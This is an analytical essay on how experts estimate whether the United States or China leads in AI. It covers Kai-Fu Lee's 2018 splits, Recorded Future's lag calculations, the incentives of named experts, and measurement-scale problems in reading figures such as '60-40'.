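# Who Leads in AI, the United States or China? How Expert Estimates Are Made and How Little They Are Tested

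## What does it mean to say that one country leads another in AI?

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in developing artificial intelligence, and analysts, investors and officials regularly compare the two. Many express the comparison as a number, such as a 60-40 split, a lag in months, a percentage gap, or the odds that China overtakes the United States. These estimates often conflict. Some of the conflict is about the facts, but much of it arises because people use "lead" to mean different things.

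Governments care about the size of the lead because it affects how tightly they restrict exports and how much room they see for regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay that the lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Companies care because they can lose customers as their lead shrinks. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst cited in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) expects Chinese firms to take a larger share of the world market as they catch up.

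### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The date matters because the group changes fast. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the tests of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

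Testers rank models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as competition mathematics problems or programming jobs. Some organisations combine scores from many benchmarks into one figure. These include Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development.

In late 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceXAI (Grok), which older tables list as xAI. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), and Z.ai (GLM), formerly Zhipu AI. ByteDance, Tencent, and the smartphone maker Xiaomi also build widely used models.

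These companies release their models as either open-weight or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. Most of the top American models are closed, while many Chinese firms publish their weights, as Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April. There are exceptions in both countries. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Alibaba keeps its large Qwen 4 model closed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

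Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, usually a weaker model on a stronger one's. It helps a developer who is short of chips. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, and several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress came from it. Chan takes the accusations seriously but thinks distillation can't explain all of that progress, since it improves a model only so far and Chinese labs publish original research that American researchers recognise. The dispute matters when comparing countries because a Chinese model that learned from American answers could score close to the frontier even if its developer could not have got there alone.

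Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that developers want most, and the US government limits their sale to China. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, to China.

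Despite the controls, smugglers brought chips equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors into China through 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also noted that, as of April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese firms to rent chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department has since tightened those rules, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed its planned releases as a result.

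Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms, government and the public. A country can be strong at invention but weak at diffusion if it builds excellent models that few of its factories and offices use. Another country can make heavy use of models built abroad.

### The best model, the resources behind it, and its use

A claim that one country leads in AI may be about its best model, the resources that produce its models, or how its economy and armed forces use AI. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, similarly separates the capability of frontier models from what feeds into it (talent, data, electricity) and from what happens downstream, such as sales, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion. She complains that people in Washington conflate these, and so treat a Chinese strength in any one area as evidence that China is about to win in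 all of them.

*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), an April 2026 summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that the United States still produces more top-tier models, while China installs more industrial robots. China installs them at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A speaker can therefore find support for saying that either country "leads in AI", depending on whether they mean producing models or one kind of use. A robot count is only a rough sign of AI use, though, because many factory robots repeat fixed movements and contain no AI model.

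Resources don't all favour one side either. The American lead in compute is large. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the cumulative computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Lynch warns that this comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because Beijing also invests through state-run guidance funds, which by one estimate put $912 billion into all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023.

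China leads in electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, Dan Wang wrote in November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Whether that counts as a lead in AI depends on what holds China back, and both Wang and Qian treat chips as the bottleneck today. Qian thinks electricity matters little for now, because extra power cannot make up for the advanced chips that China lacks. Wang used to expect China to win in the long run if it could ever get enough chips, since it would then have almost every other advantage. He has grown more doubtful over the past year, mainly because the compute gap keeps widening.

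Use is the hardest of the three to compare, and experts disagree about who is ahead. Chan describes Chinese policy as focused less on building human-level AI than on using AI in manufacturing, health care and government. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. A *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval Politika summarised in Russian, argues that the United States is ahead. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, the American market for business software is about ten times as large, and small Chinese hospitals that tried to adopt DeepSeek found they had no systems for collecting the data it needed.

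Much of this disagreement is about which evidence to count. Robots and government plans favour China, while business software favours the United States. Surveys of the public complicate the American case, because the United States ranks 24th for the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore.

It is even less clear who leads in military use. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence, but this describes only their aims. Qian thinks many claims of a Chinese lead mistake such aims for achievements. Both countries' armed forces publish little that would let outsiders check what they have achieved.

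### Four ways of stating a lead

A split estimate is a judgement of relative national strength given as two numbers that sum to 100, such as "60-40 to the United States". The investor Kai-Fu Lee's figures of 90-10 and 60-40 take this form. A split can be calculated for a single resource. Epoch AI's compute shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China don't sum to 100 because other countries hold the rest, but rescaling them gives a split of about 88-12. A split for AI as a whole is not based on a calculation like this unless the expert says what went into it.

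A time lag is the number of months between one country's best model reaching a level of performance and the other country's matching it. If an American model first reaches some score in January and a Chinese model first reaches it in August, the lag at that score is seven months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

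A percentage gap is the difference between two countries' best benchmark scores, expressed as a percentage of one of those scores. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives 1,503 points for the top American model and 1,464 for the top Chinese one on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese score, and newspapers repeated that figure. It is 2.6% of the American score. The choice of score hardly matters here, but it would if the two scores were far apart.

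A time lag and a percentage gap measure different things, though they can appear side by side. China Daily reported in October 2026 that the performance gap had narrowed to around 3%, on Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, and in the same article quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put China two to three months behind. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If the best American score climbs by 10 points a month, a 39-point gap amounts to about four months, but at 5 points a month it amounts to nearly eight.

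The probability of overtaking is the chance that China, or a Chinese company, moves ahead by a given date. Liu reports in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put it at "below 20 percent" for the next three to five years. Lin was speaking at a meeting of Chinese AI leaders in Beijing in January 2026, and added that even 20 percent was very optimistic.

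Reports of the meeting differ on what the 20% chance referred to. In Liu's account, the question was whether a Chinese firm would overtake the American frontrunners. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the panel is asked whether the world's leading AI company would be Chinese. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) gives 20% as the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs". That should be less likely than overtaking them by any means, since a company might also get ahead through cheaper engineering or because its rivals slowed down. All three versions concern a company rather than a country. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, on the same panel, was much more hopeful. He argued that Chinese teams catch up quickly once someone has shown that a technique works, though he also saw chips as a serious obstacle.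 Geopolitechs gives no number for his view, so it is hard to say how far apart he and Lin were.

The probability that one country will overtake the other is always a forecast. Later events can show whether the overtaking happened, and with enough such forecasts a researcher can test an expert's calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A percentage gap describes the situation on the day someone collected the scores. A split is a forecast if the expert gives it for a future year, and otherwise describes the present.

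An analyst can measure the time lag exactly only for levels that the follower has already reached. "China is seven months behind" may be a description, meaning that today's best Chinese model matches the best American model of seven months ago, or a forecast that China will need seven months to match today's best American model. The two lags are equal only if the lag stays constant, and some observers doubt that it will. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models from any country were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware, noting that many Chinese models are open-weight, reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as chips became harder to rent and American labs defended themselves better against distillation.

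## Where did the 90-10 and 60-40 estimates come from, and how do experts form such judgements?

The best-known splits come from Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018. Lee had built AI products at Apple, Microsoft and Google, and run Google's Chinese business until 2009. By then he headed Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm that put more money into AI than into any other field.

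Lee sorted AI's uses into four "waves" and gave each wave one split for 2018 and another for five years later, but he gave no single number for AI as a whole. *The Four Waves of A.I* (Lee, 2018), an essay for Fortune magazine, describes the waves. Internet AI learns from what people click and buy online to choose what to show them. Business AI finds patterns in records that banks, insurers and hospitals already hold, such as which borrowers tend to default. Perception AI uses cameras, microphones and sensors for tasks such as face and speech recognition. Autonomous AI controls machines that move, such as self-driving cars and factory robots.

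The table gives the splits from the book with the United States first, so what Lee called 60-40 in China's favour appears as 40-60.

| Wave | 2018 (US-China) | Five years on (US-China) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 50-50 | 40-60 |
| Business AI | 90-10 | 70-30 |
| Perception AI | 40-60 | 20-80 |
| Autonomous AI | 90-10 | 50-50 |

China's share rises in every row, from 10 points in internet AI to 40 in autonomous AI. Averaging the rows gives China 32.5 points out of 100 in 2018 and 55 in 2023. Lee published no such average, but it fits his prediction to audiences that autumn that China would take the lead in five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018). Xing's China Daily article, *A tale of two tech giants* (2018), described the book's forecast as a slight Chinese lead. That lead depends heavily on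 perception AI. Without it, China's average for 2023 falls to about 47 and the United States stays ahead.

### The reasoning behind the splits

Lee thought a country needed four things to become an AI superpower, which the study-guide publisher SuperSummary quotes from his book: "abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists, and a supportive policy environment". He explained how they fit together in an October 2018 talk, and the transcript is online as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*.

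Lee gave data the most weight. AI at the time relied on deep learning, which trains a network with many layers on a very large number of examples, and it improved as developers added more. Lee argued that Chinese companies had more examples because they had more users and each user did more by phone, from paying in shops to renting bicycles and filing taxes. He put each factor at three to four and called the result a tenfold difference, although multiplying them gives nine to 16. He said a Chinese company with the same skills and funding as an American one would therefore collect about ten times as much data and build better AI.

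It is hard to judge how much extra data improves a model. Ten times the data doesn't usually make a model ten times as good, and Lee's own example supports this. He said that once a lender has trained its model on a million loans, each further loan lowers the default rate by a tiny amount. The comparison also leaves out users abroad. Facebook had more than two billion users in 2018, more than the population of China.

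His argument about engineers depends on how skilled they have to be. He said Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among the world's best thousand or so experts, but China had slightly more of the top hundred thousand and many more of the top million. He thought the larger groups mattered most because the basic technique already existed and the remaining work was to apply it. He described China as "fully equipped with engineers to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI".

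Lee argued that Chinese entrepreneurs had learned to compete in a harsher market. Many had started by copying American websites. The survivors, whom he called gladiators, had learned to build products and invent business models, and they were readier than Americans to tune an AI system for profit. He told the Council that Beijing's plans worked mostly by setting a tone. As far as he knew, the State Council's 2017 plan for AI came with no central funding, but banks became more willing to buy AI software after reading it. He said local governments then spent their own money, and that one new city was building roads on two levels to keep cars away from pedestrians.

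These inputs favour different countries in different waves, which is why the splits differ so much. Lee discussed the waves in a summer 2018 interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*. In business AI, China lost most of its data advantage because its firms had not yet digitised or organised their records. He expected the American lead there to last "probably for five years or longer", which is consistent with a 70-30 split in 2023. In perception AI, he expected China to lead because its citizens were more willing to give up some privacy for convenience and security. In autonomous AI, the United States had better technology, but China could collect data sooner because it could put driverless trucks on the road without a truckers' union appealing to the president.

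In the McKinsey interview, Lee said that the United States clearly led in internet AI and that Chinese companies were catching up, but in the book he called it 50-50. He may have changed his mind within a few months, or he may have considered a small American lead close enough to 50-50. Either way, the figures aren't precise to within a few points.

### A premise that Lee thought might be wrong

All of this assumed that AI had entered a period of application, in which the country with more data and engineers would gain on the country with better researchers. Lee told the Council he was assuming that no second breakthrough like deep learning was coming, and that this assumption "may very well be wrong". If one did come, he expected the United States to lead again. According to Stanford Engineering, he also said at Stanford that the United States would struggle to keep its lead without big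 breakthroughs.

Lee's evidence for the premise was that AI had produced only one true breakthrough in about 62 years. At that rate, the chance of another is about 8 percent within five years and about 15 percent within ten. Lee didn't do this calculation, and a rate estimated from a single event is close to a guess. The rate also depends on what counts as a breakthrough, and a looser definition would include several.

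Some of what he told the Council gives reason to expect a breakthrough sooner. He said big companies had hired away the academics who were refining deep learning, so the researchers who stayed in universities were more committed than ever to finding its successor. He also said Geoffrey Hinton, whom he credited with inventing deep learning, was urging people to look for the next big thing.

Lee largely dropped the caveat when he wrote for a wider public. In the Fortune essay he states as fact that AI has moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. The splits don't include the condition either, so a reader who sees only "50-50 in five years" can't tell that the figure holds only if no breakthrough comes. Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, later told The Wire China that the prediction of Chinese leadership seemed premature.

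### From reasons to numbers

Lee gives reasons for his splits but no procedure for turning the reasons into numbers. The Council talk contains no splits at all. In the McKinsey interview he observes that the United States clearly leads in autonomous AI and that China is moving faster, and then says "I place it at a 50-50". Those two observations would fit 70-30 just as well. Going from 90-10 to 50-50 in five years means that China gains eight points a year. At four points a year the result would be 70-30, and Lee gives no reason for preferring eight to four. (He was also answering the question of who will win, so this 50-50 sounds more like betting odds than a share of capability.)

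His two ratios don't produce the splits either. A tenfold advantage would give China about 91 points out of 100 if data alone decided internet AI, or give the United States about 91 if top experts alone decided it. Lee's 50-50 lies between these results, so he may have been balancing the two factors, but he doesn't say how much weight he gave each.

Lee's list of inputs also changed with the occasion. O'Reilly, a technology publisher that runs conferences, advertised a talk in which he would discuss five factors, including speed of execution and capital but not AI scientists. His timings varied too. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, he told an audience that China could overtake the United States in business AI in as few as two years. That contradicts both the McKinsey interview and the book, unless the writer was using "business AI" loosely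 for commercial AI in general. Xing reports Lee saying that the United States was at least ten years ahead in fundamental research, but that this gave it little advantage because academics publish their work openly.

This way of judging is defensible, because investors have to decide about companies before anyone can measure the relevant facts. Lee had funded firms in several of the waves, including one that made a $300,000 robotic dishwasher for restaurants, so he may have known things about the state of each market that he could not have listed or weighted. His splits are also more specific than a phrase like "China is catching up", since the table shows that he expected the biggest change in autonomous AI. But nobody else can repeat the judgement, or find out which input to correct if it turns out to be wrong.

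### Why the estimates changed from splits to months

Nobody could score a face-recognition camera and a loan-approval system on the same test, so personal judgement was about the only way to compare the two countries across all of Lee's waves. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, American and Chinese companies began to build the same kind of product, a general-purpose language model. Outsiders could then put the same questions to all of these models and measure the lag between the two countries in months.

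In January 2025, many people suddenly wanted to know whether the United States or China led in AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, and Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value the following week.

Lee also switched to measuring the gap in months. He told Reuters in March 2025 that China had been six to nine months behind in everything, and was now probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in certain areas. He still compares the countries field by field. In VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*, from October 2025, he expects China to dominate consumer applications and robot manufacturing within years, and the United States to keep a substantial lead in research and business use of AI. This is close to the pattern of his 2018 table, but without the numbers.

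### How Recorded Future arrived at three to six months

Most people who quote a lag in months don't show how they got it. Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about security threats, published much of the data behind *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), so readers can check its work. The report concluded in May 2025 that Chinese models were likely three to six months behind.

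They took their main data from the voting site now called Arena. An appendix gives the highest American and Chinese scores for each month from January 2024 to March 2025, which is enough to work out the lag. In November 2024, for instance, the best Chinese score was 1,287. An American model had first passed that level in May, so the lag was six months.

Repeating this calculation for every month from May 2024, the earliest the appendix allows, gives lags of two to six months, averaging just under four. This agrees fairly well with the published range but less well with one of the report's key findings, that the lag is shortening. The calculated lag grew from two months to six during 2024, fell to two in January 2025 when R1 came out, and was back at four by March. Elsewhere in the report, the analysts expect it to keep fluctuating between three and six months.

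R1 also shows how much a lag depends on small choices. The analysts wrote that it cut the gap to under three months by matching OpenAI's o1, but they dated o1 to September 2024, four months before R1 came out in January. By the scores in the appendix, the lag was two months, because an early version of o1 scored 1,355 in September, two points below R1's 1,357, and no American model reached R1's score until November. Another table in the report dates the finished o1 to 17 December and puts R1 only 34 days behind it. Figures from the same report therefore put R1 about one, two or four months behind. The two-point difference is also well within the noise, since the score of the early o1 dropped 19 points between September and October.

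The analysts were inconsistent about how much of the estimate came from these scores. In the executive summary they credit Arena scores alone, but in the key findings they credit benchmarks, Arena scores and "industry expert assessments", and they give much the same list at the start of their section on the gap between models. They don't explain how they combined the three, or what they would have done if the experts had disagreed with the scores. On the page after that second list, they say their finding is similar to the assessments of other industry experts and academics. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because they had already used expert opinion to produce the estimate. The two groups of experts overlap at least in part, since both pages link to an Epoch AI essay about the training of R1.

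This probably did little to distort the estimate, because the scores alone support three to six months. It matters more for readers who take the report as an independent judgement of experts' claims.

Unlike most individual speakers, the report attaches a probability to its estimate. Its last page ties words such as "likely" to the standards of the American intelligence agencies, under which "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent. On that reading, the analysts left a 20 to 45 percent chance that the true lag was outside their range.

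### What named experts have said since 2025

Statements by seven people with very different positions show how the estimates vary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave his view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, spoke at an Amazon conference in Washington. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, issued a statement after the Financial Times quoted him as predicting that China would win the AI race. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke to CNBC. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, spoke at the same Beijing meeting at which Justin Lin of Alibaba put the chance of overtaking below 20 percent. The other two are Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University and Lee.

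| Date | Speaker | Distance between the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei | DeepSeek's V3 model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | Probably three months in some core technologies |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | Perhaps three to six months |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang | "Nanoseconds" |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis | Possibly "a matter of months" |
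| January 2026 | Tang Jie | No figure, but the gap may be widening |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin | Two to three months |

The speakers weren't all measuring the same thing. Amodei compared one Chinese model with older American ones, whereas Lee was talking about technologies and acknowledged that China was ahead in some. Huang's nanoseconds are a figure of speech. Hassabis distinguished catching up from going further, and said Chinese companies had not yet shown they could come up with something new beyond the frontier. His estimate is compatible with Lin's low odds, because a company can stay a few months behind for years without overtaking.

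### What the speakers could see, and what they stood to gain

Amodei and Hassabis know more than almost anyone about the most advanced American models, because they can see their own companies' models months before the public does. They can test the models that DeepSeek or Alibaba releases, and Anthropic can also study how Chinese developers use Claude, but they can't see the Chinese models still in training. This could bias their estimates even if they are sincere, because comparing their own unreleased models with a rival's released ones will show a bigger gap than comparing released models from both sides.

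Their commercial interests are also complicated. Both sell models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so they gain if customers believe Chinese models are behind. Amodei used his essay to argue for strict export controls on chips. A lag of seven to ten months supported his argument that DeepSeek's progress was roughly what one would expect as costs fell and did not show that the controls had failed. A much shorter lag would have helped people who wanted to drop the controls, although he could also have used it to argue for tightening them.

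Huang sees who is ordering chips and how many, which the heads of AI companies don't, and Nvidia is in regular contact with developers in both countries. But he has wanted to sell more chips to China, and he has argued that the United States does better when Chinese developers depend on American hardware. The smaller the gap between the two countries, the easier it is to argue that export controls have not held China back. He went on to say in his statement that America should win by racing ahead and winning over the world's developers, which is also Nvidia's business strategy.

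Sacks, a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, could have drawn on intelligence reports that the public can't read, but outsiders can't tell whether he did. His estimate of a three-to-six-month lag matches the range Recorded Future had published a month earlier, and both may reflect the same public scores. In the same appearance, he warned that regulating American AI too tightly could hand the market to China, an argument that a short lag supports. He also played down the risk of chip smuggling.

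Speakers in China know firsthand how hard it is to get chips. Tang's company, Z.ai, has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025, so he had good reason to understand how the shortage was affecting Chinese research. Z.ai had just listed its shares in Hong Kong when he spoke, and the founder of a newly listed company normally has an incentive to sound optimistic. That makes his warning about a widening gap more credible, as it does Lin's estimate of below 20 percent. But a Chinese developer who says his country is falling behind may also be asking Beijing for help with chips. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, does much of his work at Tsinghua with industry. He can follow Chinese laboratories closely but has no inside view of the American ones.

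Lee is the clearest case of an expert with both knowledge of the field and a financial interest in it. He told the Council in 2018 that his firm was "basically investing exclusively in China", although The Register had described it as investing in startups in both nations. He knew that the government's 2017 plan had made banks more willing to buy AI because the companies he had funded sold a lot more after it came out. No benchmark or national index would have shown that so early. Those sales also meant that he gained from optimism about Chinese AI while he was forecasting that China would take the lead.

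By 2025 Lee was also running 01.AI, the Chinese developer he had founded in 2023. Its models held the highest Chinese score in seven of the 15 months in Recorded Future's appendix. When Lee estimated how far behind the best Chinese models were, he was partly judging his own company's models. He also knew better than most people what it had taken to build them.

The argument for trusting insiders is that they know important facts about AI that aren't public. Published scores don't show which training runs failed, what a company is holding back or how many chips it can count on next year. People who make decisions with this information also face consequences when they are wrong. An investor who misjudges the Chinese market, for example, loses money.

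The argument against is that insiders speak in public for a purpose, often a visible one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. It linked to a letter warning that the country risked falling behind, along with a five-point plan for winning. Transformer's reporter argues that the largest American technology companies now promote the idea of a race with China at every opportunity. Some of them use it to oppose safety regulation. Because these companies gain from the belief that the lead is small, their claims about its size are weaker evidence than the same claims from someone with nothing to gain.

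Analysts with no AI company to promote can also have a commercial interest in their estimates. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence to businesses and governments, and its report advises Western companies and governments to monitor Chinese AI closely. Its customers are more likely to need that service if China is close behind. But a reader who suspects its analysts of exaggerating can recalculate the lag, because they published the scores. Readers can't do this with an estimate based on unreleased models or a conversation with a customer.

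A rough comparison with public data suggests that most speakers who gave a figure leaned towards a small gap. Lee, Sacks and Zhang all named lags shorter than Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023. Only Amodei, who said seven to ten months, did not. Timing could explain part of the difference, because Lee and Sacks spoke within months of R1's release, when the lag on Arena was unusually short.

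## What does a 60-40 split measure?

Kai-Fu Lee put perception AI at 60-40 in China's favour but didn't say what those numbers measured. The split could mean at least five things, and each would take different evidence to disprove.

A 60-40 split could describe shares of some quantity. If it means that Chinese companies earn 60% of the two countries' combined revenue from perception AI, sales figures that put them at 45% would refute it. The speaker might instead mean shares of deployments, such as cameras running face recognition, or of top models, and China's share could differ greatly between these measures. Its share of top models also depends on the cut-off, since China could have six of the ten best models but only forty of the best hundred.

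The split could be a ratio of capability, meaning that Chinese perception AI is one and a half times as good as American. To refute this, someone would need a measure of quality on which "one and a half times" makes sense, and a result on that measure showing a different ratio. If the speaker can't name such a measure, the claim can't be refuted.

A 60-40 split could be a probability, such as a 60% chance that China is ahead on a certain date. This doesn't measure the size of the lead, so an expert who gives it may expect a near tie or a large gap. One result can't refute it, because the expert also gives the United States a 40% chance of being ahead. A long run of such forecasts could show that the expert's probabilities are too high, if China turned out to be ahead in only 30% of them.

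A 60-40 split, read as a probability, leaves out the chance that some other country leads. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, points out that standard scales of probability words treat an "even chance" as 50%, which assumes only two outcomes. In a raffle with many players who hold one ticket each, the players also have an even chance, but it is much lower than 50%. Suppose an expert gives China a 45% chance of leading, the United States 30% and some third country 25%. Rescaling the first two to sum to 100 gives a 60-40 split in China's favor, although the expert thinks China will probably not lead.

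Lee could also have meant that China led in six of every ten sub-fields of perception AI. A critic could refute this by listing the sub-fields and finding that China led in only four of ten, but the result would depend on who drew up the list and how they decided who leads. In his 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, computer vision and face recognition were all Chinese. If those were the sub-fields and company value decided the leader, the split would be 100-0. But he also said that China was still "substantially behind" on the technology side of AI, so judging by technology would have lowered China's share.

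Finally, Lee may have thought "China is slightly ahead" and picked a number that sounded about right. In that case the split conveys only which country is ahead and roughly by how much. Evidence that the United States was ahead, or that China was far ahead, would make the claim false, but no evidence could distinguish 60-40 from 65-35. This seems the most likely reading of Lee's table, because every figure in it is a multiple of ten and Teigen lists round numbers among the ways people hedge.

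### When "nine times stronger" makes sense

Whether a 90-10 split means "nine times" depends on the kind of scale behind it. The standard account is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). A British committee had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and had ended as divided as it began. Stevens proposed several kinds of measurement, which he distinguished by how much someone could change the numbers without defeating their purpose.

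On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers only put things in order, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention. Stevens's example is temperature. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. Written as a split, the two temperatures are 67-33 in Celsius and 58-42 in Fahrenheit.

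A ratio scale has a true zero, which means none of the quantity being measured. The only change it allows is a change of unit, such as from inches to centimetres, so "twice as much" stays true in any unit. Lengths and counts are on ratio scales. Stevens notes that periods of time are too, though dates are not. A lag of 14 months is therefore twice as long as a lag of seven, but it may not be twice as hard to close.

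A split can therefore be read as a ratio only if the quantity behind it has a true zero. Compute does, so the 88-12 split from Epoch AI's figures means the United States has about seven times as much compute as China.

Scores for the best models often have no meaningful zero, so the split between them depends on where the scale starts. On the voting site Arena, the top American and Chinese models had 1,503 and 1,464 points. Only the differences between Arena scores carry information, so the site could subtract 1,400 from every score without changing its predictions of how people would vote. The published scores give a split of 51-49 in favor of the United States. After the subtraction, the scores would be 103 and 64, and the split would be 62-38. The percentage gap between the two models would also jump, from 2.7% to 61%.

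The 39-point difference does imply one meaningful split. Under the usual formula for ratings of this kind, people should prefer the American model's answer in about 56% of votes, leaving ties aside. Anyone can count votes to check this share, and it stays the same wherever Arena sets the zero on its scale.

Scale type also affects averages. Averaging Lee's four rows assumes that ten points in internet AI represent the same amount of strength as ten points in autonomous AI. If Lee's numbers are ranks, nobody knows whether that is true. Stevens warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal, but he acknowledged that they often gave psychologists useful results and saw no good in banning them. Some statisticians reject Stevens's scheme more broadly. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain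 that people who use it to choose statistical methods ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Their complaint is about choosing methods and doesn't affect the temperature example, so an expert who calls one country nine times stronger still has to specify what it has nine times as much of.

### One set of facts, several splits

An invented example shows how much readings of a 60-40 split can differ. Two countries, A and B, both make face and speech recognition systems. Country A has 6 million systems in use and Country B has 2 million. On a test of 100 questions, A's best model gets 88 right and B's gets 92. An industry group divides the field into ten sub-fields and finds A ahead in six. A forecaster gives A a 30% chance of having the higher-scoring model at the end of next year. An investor who knows all this calls A "slightly ahead overall" and records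 that as a 60-40 split.

| What the split measures | Country A | Country B | Split (A-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 6 million | 2 million | 75-25 |
| Best model, answers right | 88 | 92 | 49-51 |
| Best model, answers wrong | 12 | 8 | 40-60 |
| Sub-fields led | 6 | 4 | 60-40 |
| Chance of the best model next year | 30% | 70% | 30-70 |
| Investor's verbal judgement | "slightly ahead" | | 60-40 |

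The splits in the example range from 75-25 for A to 70-30 for B, even though nobody has made a mistake or disputes the facts. The two 60-40 splits for A are unrelated. The industry group counted sub-fields, while the investor gave an overall impression, which another investor might have written as 55-45.

The test results produce two different splits, even though counts of right and wrong answers both have a true zero. B's model gets only slightly more answers right, but A's makes one and a half times as many errors. Neither count measures capability in general. If the testers added 100 easy questions that both models got right, the split by correct answers would move to about 49.5-50.5, while the split by errors would stay at 40-60. For a bank that uses face recognition to stop fraud, errors are probably the better guide.

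The sub-field count is just as easy to change. Suppose three of A's six sub-fields are kinds of face recognition, and the industry group counts them as one. A now leads in four of eight sub-fields, and the split is 50-50.

### What a single split leaves out

Two experts can both give a 60-40 split overall and still disagree widely about individual areas of AI. Suppose each divides AI into five equally weighted areas. One thinks Country A is ahead by 60-40 in every area. The other thinks A is ahead by 95-5, 90-10 and 85-15 in three areas and behind by 15-85 in the other two, which also averages 60-40.

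The difference appears when someone changes the weights, which anyone building a national index also has to choose. If the two areas where A trails count double, the second expert's figure becomes 47-53, while the first expert's stays at 60-40. The difference also matters if one area limits the rest. If one of A's weak areas is the supply of advanced chips, its large leads elsewhere might not last, and an average would not show this. Lee avoided some of the problem by publishing four splits instead of one. His 2018 figures for China ranged from 10 points to 60.

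A split alone also doesn't show how sure the expert is. One person's 60-40 might mean "somewhere between 55 and 65" and another's "somewhere between 30 and 90". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* suggests that intelligence agencies could drop probability words and report only numerical ranges. A range could then represent the analyst's credible interval, the span that the analyst thinks very probably contains the true value. An expert could likewise give a range for a split.

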